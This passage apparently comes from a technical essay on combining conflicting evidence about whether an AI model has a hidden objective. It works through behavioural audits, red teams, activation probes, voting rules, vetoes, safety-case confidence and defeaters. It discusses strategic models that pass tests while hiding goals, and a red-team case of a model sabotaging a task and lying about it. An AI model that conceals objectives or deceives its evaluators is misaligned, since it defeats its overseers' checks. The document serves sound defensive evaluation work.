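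The same calculation for the two clean results gives a likelihood ratio between 0.22 and 0.47. If the activation tools and the behavioural tests are independent of each other, the probability of a hidden objective is between 3.6% and 33%. Without any assumption about dependence, the four verdicts are compatible with every probability from 0 to 100%. The 46% in the earlier table is above the 3.6% to 33% range because it is based on the assumption that the audit and the red team cannot detect this kind of hidden objective, in which case their measured hit rates do not apply.

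## Votes, vetoes, thresholds and ranges

In many safety reviews, each source gives a pass or fail result, and the developer applies a rule such as "any flag blocks the release" instead of calculating a probability. These rules are easy to set in advance, but each one suits only certain error rates and consequences of being wrong. The calculations in this section assume that the sources' errors are independent unless otherwise stated.

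### Counting flags

Under the "any flag blocks" rule, a model with a hidden objective gets through only if all four sources miss it, which happens 2.4% of the time (40% × 50% × 20% × 60%). A sound model gets through only if no source raises a false alarm, which happens 61.6% of the time (95% × 90% × 80% × 90%). The same method gives the results for other rules.

| Rule for holding a model | Flawed models held | Sound models held |
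|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 97.6% | 38.4% |
| At least two flags | 80.4% | 6.1% |
| At least three flags | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| All four flags | 9.6% | 0.01% |

The developer's model has two flags and two clean results, so the developer would hold it back under either of the first two rules and release it under the others. To choose between the rules, the developer needs to know how bad it would be to release an unsafe model and how bad it would be to hold back a safe one.

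### How costs set the threshold

Suppose that releasing a model with a hidden objective costs k times as much as needlessly holding a sound one. If p is the probability of a hidden objective, releasing the model has an expected cost of k × p, and holding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Holding is cheaper when

p > 1/(k + 1)

If a missed problem is ten times as bad as a needless hold, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. The linear pool's 9.9% and the multiplicative pool's 16.5% are above this threshold, and the logarithmic pool's 6.8% is below it, so the developer would hold the model using either of the first two formulas and release it using the third.

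The three pools lead to different decisions only if a missed problem is between about 5 and 14 times as bad as a needless hold. All three lead to a hold at a ratio of 20 and to release at a ratio of 4. A developer who sets the ratio first may find that the choice of formula doesn't matter. Setting it first also prevents the developer from adjusting it later to get a preferred decision. For example, lowering the ratio from 10 to 8 would raise the threshold to 11.1% and change the linear pool's result from hold to release.

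### The best rule for combining flags

Taking logarithms turns the multiplicative pool's product of likelihood ratios into a sum. If L₁ to L₄ are the four likelihood ratios, the developer should hold the model when

ln L₁ + ln L₂ + ln L₃ + ln L₄ > ln(1/k) − ln(prior odds)

With k = 10 and prior odds of 1/19, the right-hand side is ln 1.9, or 0.64. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, solved this problem for sensors that each send a yes-or-no decision to a central processor. Viswanathan and Varshney (1997), in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, describe the solution as comparing a weighted sum of the decisions with a threshold. Each decision's weight depends on its sensor's rates of false alarms and misses.

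| Source | Points for a flag | Points for a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | +2.48 | −0.87 |
| Red team | +1.61 | −0.59 |
| Activation probe | +1.39 | −1.39 |
| Activation readout | +1.39 | −0.41 |

The developer's verdicts add up to −0.87 − 0.59 + 1.39 + 1.39, or 1.32, which is above the threshold of 0.64, so the developer should hold the model. An audit flag adds the most points because the audit rarely raises false alarms, and a clean probe result subtracts the most because the probe misses the fewest flawed models.

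With these numbers, every pair of flags scores above 0.64 even if the other two sources are clean, and no single flag does, so the best possible rule here is "at least two flags". The next table shows the weighted total of mistakes per 1,000 models, 50 of them flawed, counting a needless hold as 1 and a missed problem as 10. It also shows the ratios between these two weights at which each rule is the best way to use the four verdicts.

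| Rule for holding a model | Cost per 1,000 models | Best when a missed problem costs |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 377 | 81 to 487 times a needless hold |
| At least two flags | 156 | 9 to 17 times |
| At least three flags | 292 | 0.6 to 1.1 times |
| All four flags | 452 | 0.02 to 0.12 times |

Between these ranges, the best rule treats the sources differently. At a ratio of 20, for example, the developer should hold the model if only the audit flags it, but not if only one of the other sources does. Above a ratio of 487, even four clean results would not justify release. With four sources there are 168 rules under which an extra flag never turns a hold into a release, and with five there are 7,581, so nobody is likely to find the best one by intuition. Counting flags is always enough only when the sources are equally accurate. The best rule is then to act when at least k of the n sources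 flag, for some number k, as Viswanathan and Varshney explain.

Some developers may be unwilling to put a number on how bad a missed problem would be. They can instead limit one kind of error and minimise the other, which is called the Neyman–Pearson criterion. If the developer insists on catching at least 95% of flawed models, the best rule is to hold a model after any flag, unless the readout alone flagged it. This rule catches 96.0% of flawed models and holds 31.6% of sound ones, whereas the "any flag" rule holds 38.4% of sound ones.

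A flag also doesn't show how strong the signal was. Suppose half of the probe's correct flags are strong signals, but only a tenth of its false alarms are. A strong flag then has a likelihood ratio of 40/2, or 20, and a weak one has a ratio of 40/18, or 2.2. With the other three verdicts unchanged, the probability of a hidden objective is 50% after a strong flag and 9.9% after a weak one. Reporting only "flag" gives 16.5% in both cases.

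*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* extends Chair and Varshney's solution to sources with shared errors, but using the extension requires knowing the correlations among every group of sources.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. In the version that Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004) give in *Democracy and Argument*, an odd number of voters judge whether a claim is true, each has the same probability of being right, above 50%, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. For example, if three voters are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

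The theorem still holds if the voters differ in accuracy, as long as their average is above 50%, and if opinion leaders influence them a little. But strongly correlated errors remove most of the benefit of voting, as they did for the nine language-model judges whose majority was barely better than the best judge.

A testing tool can be accurate overall and still miss most flawed models. The activation readout correctly clears 90% of sound models but flags only 40% of flawed ones. A majority vote of 11 such readouts with independent errors would catch only 25% of flawed models, fewer than a single readout, and adding more readouts would lower that share further. With the same prior and losses from wrong decisions as before, the developer should hold the model if at least three of the 11 readouts flag it. This rule would catch 88% of flawed models and hold 9% of sound ones.

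When voters differ in accuracy, a majority can also be less accurate than the best voter. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives an example with five independent experts who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 82% of the time. The best weight for each expert is the logarithm of that expert's odds of being right. This is a special case of Chair and Varshney's rule, for sources that are equally accurate on true and false claims. These weights give the best expert more weight than the other four combined, so the group always follows that expert and is right 90% of the time.

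The weights need not be exact. In the same example, someone with a poor idea of the experts' accuracy might set weights so that the best expert is outvoted only when all four others disagree with that expert. The group would still be right 89.8% of the time.

### Whether one strong finding should have a veto

Under a veto, one source's flag stops a release regardless of the other results. The main reason to use one is that clean results may be weaker evidence than their measured error rates suggest. If only the audit flags a model, the probability of a hidden objective is 5.5%, because the three clean results nearly cancel the flag. But if a strategic model could pass the other three tests every time, those clean results would carry almost no information, and the probability would be 39%. A developer who isn't sure which case applies has good reason not to let clean results outweigh a serious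 flag.

Some findings are also strong enough to act as vetoes without a special rule. Suppose the red team repeatedly gets the model to sabotage a task and lie about it, and such transcripts turn up for 10% of models with a hidden objective and 0.05% of models without one. The likelihood ratio is 200, so the probability of a hidden objective is 42% even if the other three sources are clean. With a threshold of 9.1%, any red-team finding with a ratio above 27 would outweigh three clean results. An audit finding would need a ratio above 20.5, but an ordinary audit flag has a ratio of only 12. It would become strong enough if the audit's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 2.9%.

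The case against vetoes is that false alarms accumulate. If every tool has a veto and an independent 10% false-alarm rate, the developer will hold back 34% of sound models with four tools, 65% with ten and 88% with 20. Even a nearly useless new tool would make a release harder, so the developer would have a reason to run fewer tests. Teams would also face pressure to make their tools less sensitive. Viswanathan and Varshney report that, with a large number of sensors, acting on any single flag and requiring unanimity are both suboptimal.

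These arguments support giving a veto to certain kinds of finding rather than to every tool. The developer could define these kinds before testing. One example is harmful behaviour that a second team has reproduced in a realistic setting. A lone flag from a tool that often raises false alarms is a better reason for further testing than for an automatic block.

### The discursive dilemma

Voting creates a different problem when a safety claim depends on several others. Suppose a model is safe to release only if it has no hidden objective and its safeguards would stop criminals from misusing it, and three reviewers disagree about whether it meets these conditions.

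| | No hidden objective | Safeguards work | Safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | yes | yes | yes |
| Second reviewer | yes | no | no |
| Third reviewer | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer's judgments are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the modern study of this problem to court cases. A majority of judges may find that a contract forbade an action, and a majority may find that the defendant did it, yet a majority may also find that the defendant is not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this problem the discursive dilemma because it can affect any group that must judge connected claims.

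A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. The reviewers would approve the model by the first method and reject it by the second. Bovens and Rabinowicz compared how often the two methods reach the right answer. Voting on the premises is always at least as likely to reach it for the right reasons. If three reviewers each judge each of the two premises correctly 80% of the time, independently, the majority vote is right on both premises about 80% of the time, but at least two reviewers are each right about both premises only about 70% of the time.

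Voting on the conclusion can be right more often than voting on each premise when there are few voters, their accuracy is low and the claim is probably false. A reviewer who wrongly doubts one premise and misses a real fault in the other still votes correctly to reject the model.

| What is true of the model | Approved by voting on the premises | Approved by voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
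| Both premises hold | 80% | 70% |
| One premise fails | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Both premises fail | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz left open how bad each of these mistakes is. For this panel, if each premise has a 90% chance of being true and the two are independent, voting on the conclusion has a lower expected loss only when approving an unsafe model is more than about 18 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. If each premise has an 80% chance, voting on the conclusion already has a lower expected loss when approving an unsafe model is 10 times as bad.

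Voting on premises has two other weaknesses. A reviewer who wants to block a release can vote against a premise they accept. The result can depend on how finely the group divides the argument. For example, a majority might doubt that monitoring would stop an attack, and a different majority might doubt that access controls would, while most reviewers believe that at least one of them would. If the group voted on each safeguard separately, it would reject a claim that most of its members accept.

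Probabilities make the dilemma less severe. Suppose each "yes" in the reviewers' table stands for 90%, each "no" stands for 20%, and every reviewer treats the premises as independent. Averaging the reviewers' probabilities gives 67% for each premise, and multiplying these gives 44% for the conclusion. Averaging the reviewers' own conclusions of 81%, 18% and 18% gives 39%. Both methods now put the probability that the model is safe below 50%.

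*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops a method that pools opinions on the premises first, then uses the results to constrain the claims that depend on them. This suits safety reviews in which different people know about different premises, because an expert on safeguards need not have an opinion about hidden objectives. It also shows which premise is weakest. Reviewers should still record their own probability for the final claim, since a large gap between that probability and the derived one may mean that the argument omits something that worries them.

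### Ranges of probabilities

A single pooled probability hides how much the sources disagree. A developer can show the disagreement by reporting a lower and an upper probability, an approach called imprecise probability. The usual method is to apply Bayes' rule under every set of assumptions that seems reasonable and report the lowest and highest results. If the developer accepts any prior from 2% to 10%, the four verdicts give a probability of a hidden objective between 7.1% and 29%.

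Reporting the lowest and highest probabilities from individual sources does not work, because that range can exclude the correct combined probability. If the probe and the readout both flag a model, each flag alone gives a probability of 17.4%, so the range is a single number. The correct probability for two independent flags is 46%.

The statistician Peter Walley, who popularised the theory in the 1990s, interpreted the two ends as prices. The lower probability is the most someone would certainly pay for a bet that returns £1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability is the least they would certainly accept to sell that bet. At prices in between, they need not buy or sell.

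Critics of ranges ask how someone who cannot state one exact probability could state two exact endpoints. In a safety review, the more serious problem is that someone has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. A cautious reviewer can choose assumptions that widen the range to include the threshold, and an optimistic one can choose assumptions that narrow it to exclude the threshold. A range is therefore informative only if the developer publishes the assumptions behind each end.

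### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another method, in which a source can leave part of its support uncommitted. Each source divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possibilities. A probe might put 0.6 on "hidden objective" and 0.4 on "either", meaning that 0.4 of its evidence favours neither answer. The belief in a claim is the mass that supports it, and its plausibility is the mass that does not contradict it. For a hidden objective, the probe gives a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1.

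Dempster's rule combines two independent sources by multiplying every mass from one by every mass from the other. It assigns each product to the possibilities that the two masses' sets have in common. If the sets have none in common, the product counts as conflict, and K is the total of these conflicting products. The rule discards them and divides the remaining products by 1 − K so that they add up to 1.

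Suppose a clean audit assigns 0.5 to "no hidden objective" and 0.5 to "either". Combining it with the probe gives products of 0.3 for a hidden objective, 0.2 for none, 0.2 for either and 0.3 for the contradiction. Removing the contradiction and dividing by the remaining 0.7 gives a belief in a hidden objective of 43% and a plausibility of 71%. This calculation ignores how rare hidden objectives are. If the developer adds the 5% prior as a third source, belief and plausibility both become 6.2%, leaving no range between them.

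The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticised the rule with an example in which one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, while another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their chances for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict K is therefore 0.9999. The rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, so the tumour becomes certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

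Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which accompanies a statistics package, cites a 2005 paper by Rolf Haenni that attributes the problem to how Zadeh modelled the situation. If the first doctor has truly ruled out concussion and the second meningitis, only a tumour is left. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result. If each doctor instead gives 1% to the disease they had excluded and 98% to their main diagnosis, the probability of a tumour falls from 100% to 0.5%.

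A second reply is to allow for sources that may be unreliable. Viswanathan and Varshney describe work that discounts reports from sensors that may be jammed or defective before combining those reports. If each doctor's report keeps 90% of its mass and the other 10% goes to "any disease", belief in a tumour falls to about 1%.

The R Project's solution assumes only that at least one doctor is right. It puts 98% of the mass on "meningitis or concussion" and gives a tumour a plausibility of 2%. The method doesn't choose between the two main diagnoses, so the conflict stays visible.

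These replies show how to avoid the absurd result, but they require someone to notice the conflict and change the model. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues that the rule itself is at fault, because it can let one source determine the answer and cannot handle conflicts between sources. Zadeh (1986) pointed out in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that the theory, as usually presented, is also hard to master. This matters if executives have to act on the result.

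For a yes-or-no claim and sources with known error rates, likelihood ratios are simpler than belief functions and take proper account of base rates. The developer can still report the conflict by stating how unusual the verdicts are. Two clean results and two flags appear together in 6.4% of models with a hidden objective and 1.7% of models without one. If both figures were far lower, the developer should question the error rates before trusting any combined probability. Belief functions are more useful when a source supports a group of possibilities without distinguishing between them.

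### When the range includes the threshold

After allowing for unknown dependence within each pair of similar tools, the developer's range was 3.6% to 33%. The 9.1% threshold lies inside that range, so the choice between release and a hold depends on which reasonable assumptions the developer makes.

The developer can choose the action with the lower worst-case expected loss. That loss is equivalent to 3.3 needless holds for releasing the model and 0.96 for holding it, so the developer should hold it. Alternatively, the developer can minimise the greatest possible regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best action had the true probability been known. With two actions, this means comparing the midpoint of the range with the threshold. The midpoint, 18%, is above the threshold, so the developer should again hold the model. The two methods can disagree. For a range of 2% to 15%, the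 worst-case method favours a hold and the regret method favours release.

The developer can also consider a more limited release. If releasing the model only to closely monitored staff made a missed problem only as harmful as a needless hold, the threshold would rise to 50%, above the whole range. That would justify the limited release, provided the monitoring reduces the harm that much.

Running one more test is often the best response, but only if its result could change the decision. If the single estimate is 16.5%, a clean result from another readout with independent errors would lower the probability only to 11.6%, which is still above the threshold for holding the model. The developer would hold the model whatever the result, so running the readout would waste money.

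A new independent test with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would be much more useful. A clean result would lower the probability to 2.1%, and a flag would raise it to 64%. The expected loss from mistakes would fall from 0.84 to 0.25, so the test is worth running if doing so is less than 0.59 times as bad as a needless hold. The full range would also fall below the threshold after a clean result (0.4% to 5.2%) and above it after a flag (25% to 82%).

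The extra test should not share a blind spot with the earlier ones. The developer can use the earlier verdicts to set how readily the new test flags a model. Viswanathan and Varshney show that two detectors working in sequence, with the second using the first one's decision, can do at least as well as two that report separately. But the developer should fix the new test's threshold, and the action that will follow each result, before running it. Otherwise a team that wants to release the model can keep ordering tests until one doesn't flag it.

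## Joining several lines of evidence in one safety argument

The developer's four sources all bear on one claim, that the model has no hidden objective. A full safety case also needs claims about the model's skills, its safeguards and the people who monitor it, and the way doubts about these claims combine depends on how the argument connects them. If the conclusion requires three independent claims to all be true, and each has a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 73% chance. An argument can also have separate lines, which safety engineers call legs, that each support the same conclusion. Three independent legs that each leave a 10% doubt about the conclusion leave a 0.1% doubt together.

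### Claims that must all hold

Barrett and colleagues, who ran the Delphi panel of language models, also calculated how sure a developer must be of each part of an argument when every part has to hold. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases.

One example is a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Its conclusion is that if attackers find a new way to use an AI system, the developer will detect this and take the system offline within seven days. Three claims support it: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Each claim rests on a piece of evidence and on a side-claim stating the conditions under which that evidence supports it. Another side-claim is that the three claims together are enough to support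 the conclusion, which makes seven parts.

If the parts are independent and each has probability p, the conclusion has probability p⁷. For 95% overall confidence,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%

The second calculation adds up the doubts. The chance that at least one part is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so overall confidence is at least 1 − 7(1 − p). Setting this to 95% gives

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 99.29%

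By either method, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each part. The two methods agree closely only because the doubts are small. Barrett and colleagues used lower figures as an illustration, such as 60% for the evidence on monitoring. With those figures, multiplying the confidences gave an overall confidence of 20%, while adding the doubts gave zero.

Barrett and colleagues write that both methods assume independence, but the sum of doubts gives a valid lower limit on confidence regardless of how the parts depend on one another. Shared causes help in this kind of argument. If all seven parts would fail together or not at all, 99.3% confidence in each gives 99.3% confidence in the conclusion. The three claims in the fragment probably share causes, since the same budget and staff might support them all.

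The researchers expect 99.3% confidence to be extremely hard to reach for any claim in the fragment, which is only a small piece of a much larger case. If the full case had 50 independent parts, each would need 99.9% confidence to reach 95% overall, and even 95% may be too low for a catastrophic risk. However, the researchers limit this result to arguments whose claims are independent and must all hold, and they suggest that several diverse arguments for one claim might do better. A developer could also include a probability in the claim, because it is easier to be confident that "the chance of damage above a stated amount is at most 1%" than that there is no risk at all.

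The calculation gives 90.4% for five independent claims at 98% each. Deleting one claim raises the result to 92.2%, even if the argument still depends on it. Barrett and colleagues note that a more thorough case, which states more of its assumptions, will therefore tend to get a lower figure. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the figure by hand to compensate, but the result then depends on who adjusts it.

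### Fitting the calculation to the argument

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either method for general use, because both methods give very low confidence figures for the top claim of any large argument, almost regardless of its structure. They now choose the calculation according to how the claims relate to each other.

The cyberattack fragment is a chain, because each step matters only if the previous ones succeeded. The right calculation multiplies the chance of detection by the chance of revision given detection, and then by the chance of removal given both. The illustrative figures for the three steps, including their side-claims, were 48%, 81% and 56%. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that these figures were already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the product of 21.8% is exact for the three steps.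 The newer method therefore does not raise the low result in the example that prompted it.

They use a weighted average for an argument divided by hazard. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second alone and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%. The average is 90.5%. This is correct if the system will meet only one of these circumstances, with those probabilities. But a model with millions of users will meet all of them, so all three claims have to hold. If the claims are independent, the confidence that they all hold is 68%. An assessor should check which case applies before using the average.

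### Separate legs for one claim

The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to include a claim about how often its protection software would fail when called on. The argument had two legs, one based on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished system. Engineers had built such arguments for years without a theory of how much a second leg adds. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) addresses that question.

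In a follow-up, *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004), they call two legs independent if their doubts multiply. Two legs that each give 90% confidence then leave a doubt of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so together they give 99%. They thought real legs were unlikely to be independent. If the legs' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both are wrong is

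0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.037

so confidence falls to 96.3%. The second leg now removes 63% of the doubt left by the first, instead of 90%. As with testing tools, a leg that an engineer designs around the known weaknesses of another can be worth more than an independent one.

Multiplying doubts also leaves out the prior. If each of two independent legs would raise the probability of a claim from 80% to 90% on its own, Bayes' rule gives 95.3% for both together, while multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 99%. If each would raise it from 10% to 90%, Bayes' rule gives 99.9%. The two methods agree here only when the prior is about 45%. Likelihood ratios are safer for a rare flaw such as a hidden objective, where the developer starts 95% sure that the model is sound.

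Bloomfield and Rushby handle doubt about independence with another side-claim. Their example combines testing, at 95% confidence, with static analysis (checking a program's code without running it), at 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the two lines of evidence are independent, they multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is lower than testing alone. That is too pessimistic if dependence is the only worry, because testing would still support 95% confidence by itself. Using 95% for the 10% chance that the two lines overlap completely, and 99.5% otherwise, gives 99.05%.

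The best reason to add a second line of evidence is that more evidence of one kind eventually stops helping. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider a protection system that meets 4,603 realistic test demands without failing, which gives 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. This assumes that the tests resemble real use. If the assessor is 99% sure that they do, and conservatively treats the claim as false if they don't, the doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%. No amount of further testing could bring it below 1%. An AI developer who runs more and more audits with the same judge model has the same problem, and needs a line of evidence that does not rely on that judge.

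### How good news can lower confidence

A second favourable result can even make a claim less credible. Littlewood and Wright (2007) found this in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, using a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with a table stating how the probability of each depends on others. The claim was again that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first line of evidence was a run of tests in which an "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output is right, found no failures. The second was a mathematical proof that the program meets its written specification.

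With some reasonable-looking inputs, adding the second leg of the argument reduced doubt as expected. The doubt was about 12% with either leg alone and 4.5% with both. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%, which is too optimistic because an error in the specification could invalidate both the proof and the test oracle.

Other inputs gave a stranger result.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
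|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful proof alone | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Each result raises confidence on its own, yet adding the proof to the tests makes the doubt almost 90 times as large. This happens because the expert in this example was almost certain beforehand that the specification was correct, but still gave the program less than a 1% chance of being fault-free. If the program has faults, a proof against a correct specification should nearly always fail. Littlewood and Wright also conservatively assumed that any program would pass against a wrong specification. A successful proof was therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification was wrong as if it was correct, and it raised the chance of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification probably meant a wrong oracle too, so the clean tests lost most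 of their value as evidence.

Favorable evidence can also lower confidence in a single-leg argument. With another set of inputs, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because a faulty oracle became a more plausible explanation for the lack of failures than a good system. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems, and they concede that some of their inputs look unrealistic. They present the result mainly as a warning against trusting a Bayesian network's output without understanding what drives it.

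In AI testing, a spotless audit can be a sign that the judge model is broken. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the judge is broken. A working judge would find nothing to criticise in 1% of audits, and a broken one would never find anything. After a spotless audit, the chance that the judge is broken rises to 67%. The developer can guard against this by adding transcripts with known misbehaviour to the audit and checking that the judge catches them.

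### Defeaters

The developer in the running example might argue that the model has no hidden objective because the audit and the red team both came back clean. The probe's flag would then be a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt that inference.

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved doubt against it, called a defeater, counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the case. The team has to investigate. If they refute the defeater, the claim counts as supported again. If they confirm it, they have to change the model or the argument. They may leave a defeater unresolved only after showing that it poses a negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also count the defeaters left unresolved, since ten minor ones might be acceptable where a hundred would not.

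Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing critics to look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety case might be wrong. They compare the case's writers to a defence lawyer, who can be one-sided without doing harm as long as someone equally determined argues the other side. Before the critics start, the writers attack their own case, for example by imagining that it has failed and asking why. If there are many defeaters, Barrett and colleagues suggest starting with those that are likely to be true, would matter most and take little effort to check.

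They leave open whether refuting a defeater should restore the earlier confidence or raise it. For a flag with a known likelihood ratio, the answer follows from Bayes' rule. The probe's flag multiplied the odds of a hidden objective by 4. Suppose the investigators find an innocent explanation for 90% of the probe's false alarms, but also for 30% of its correct flags. Finding one for this flag multiplies the odds by 30/90, or one third. Together, the flag and its refutation multiply the odds by 4/3, so confidence in the model ends up slightly lower than before the flag. If the 90% rate stays the same, the developer ends up more confident than before only if the investigators explain away fewer than 22.5% of correct flags.

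### A doubt to resolve or a number to combine

One reason to treat a conflicting result as a defeater is that a single confidence score can hide a serious weakness. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods and built examples in which they gave absurd answers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these examples. With some methods, an argument with 19 strong claims and one very weak one still gets a high score. If the strong claims are at 95% and the weak one is at 5%, a plain average is 90.5%. Dividing a claim into smaller ones can also change the score. The average of 95% and 50% is 72.5%, but replacing the first claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises it to 90.9%. In a third example, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence that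 the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

Investigating why two results conflict may also reveal a fixable fault that would remain if the results were only combined. In the well-known case of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers had serious concerns about the rubber seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of unknowns, and the shuttle was lost.

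Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these failures come from using numbers to decide whether an argument is sound. In their method, reviewers first resolve the defeaters and check the logic, and only then estimate confidence. Reviewers would therefore have rejected the argument with one very weak claim before calculating an average. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that dividing a claim into ten should not change the result much, because each part of a divided test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole campaign did.

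This answers the absurd examples but not the more basic objection that the methods are unproven. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the methods gives trustworthy results when working safety engineers use it, because proponents usually offer a plausible example instead of an experiment or a study of past cases. Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on examples in their report, and they describe the inputs to one as "plucked from the air". Nobody has yet shown that arguments rated at 95% turn out to be right about 95% of the time.

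The case for numbers is that a release decision needs them anyway. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that a proper risk assessment has to quantify confidence in the claim. Words can conceal disagreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials read different odds into the phrase "fair chance". A number also makes it possible to work out what happens if the safety case is wrong:

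overall risk = P(case is right) × risk if right + P(case is wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a serious incident is 1 in 10,000. Its reviewers are 95% sure the argument is right, and if it is wrong, the chance would be 2%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A reader who saw only the 1 in 10,000 figure would miss this.

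If every conflict is treated only as a defeater, an unexplained flag from any one tool can block the whole case, which gives the team a strong motive to find an innocent explanation. In the running example, the four verdicts give a 16.5% probability of a hidden objective if the sources are independent. An innocent explanation from investigators who explain away 30% of correct flags would lower this to 6.2%, below the 9.1% threshold for holding the model. If they explain away 60% of correct flags, the probability falls only to 11.6%, and the developer should still hold the model. A report that only marks the defeater as refuted would not show which of these cases applies.

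When results conflict, the developer should first investigate why, because knowing the cause is more useful than averaging the results. It should then assign the investigation's outcome a likelihood ratio, as it would for any other evidence. The developer can estimate that ratio the same way it would for a tool, by giving the investigators flags from both model organisms and clean controls.

### Evidence from before the tests

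Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without its most important parts. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case at the beginning of a project and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues say the resulting argument is that a model is safe because its developer tested it and found no problem. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash.

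Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template from which Barrett and colleagues took their fragment. The template gives evidence for the claim that the system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. A safety case like this can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues connect this with a complaint by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They answer that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

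Their criticism matters for conflicting results because a developer has more ways to respond earlier in development. If a probe first flags a model a week before release, the easiest response is to explain the flag away. During training, the developer could still change the data or the method. Records from development could also form a separate leg of the safety argument. For example, a developer who removed material about biological weapons from the training data has a reason to expect the model to lack that knowledge, and this reason does not depend on whether the model showed its full ability in a test.

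The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because engineers can calculate from a wing's design what load will break it, but nobody can yet calculate from a training recipe whether a model will have a hidden objective. Careful development can make a flaw less likely and may make its cause easier to trace, but the developer still has to rely heavily on tests of the finished model.

### Whether evidence from inside the model can carry weight

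In the running example, the model's behaviour looks good but its activations look bad. Researchers disagree about how much such internal evidence should count in an argument meant to convince other people.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* defends the most sceptical view. Suppose a well-tested tool reports that an action would have terrible consequences and is unlikely to be an accident, but no human can see what is wrong with the action, even after an explanation. The essay predicts that the people in charge would not withdraw a valuable model on that basis, or because a deception probe fired in a suspicious pattern. It concludes that convincing evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

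The essay still describes several uses for internal tools. They could help a red team find an input that makes the model do something plainly harmful, or help show whether sabotage was deliberate. Staff who trust the tools could take more precautions with the model. A company could also commit in advance to act on a particular internal result, so that nobody would need persuading afterwards. The essay makes an exception for internal evidence with direct behavioural support, such as malicious reasoning that reliably predicts what the model does next.

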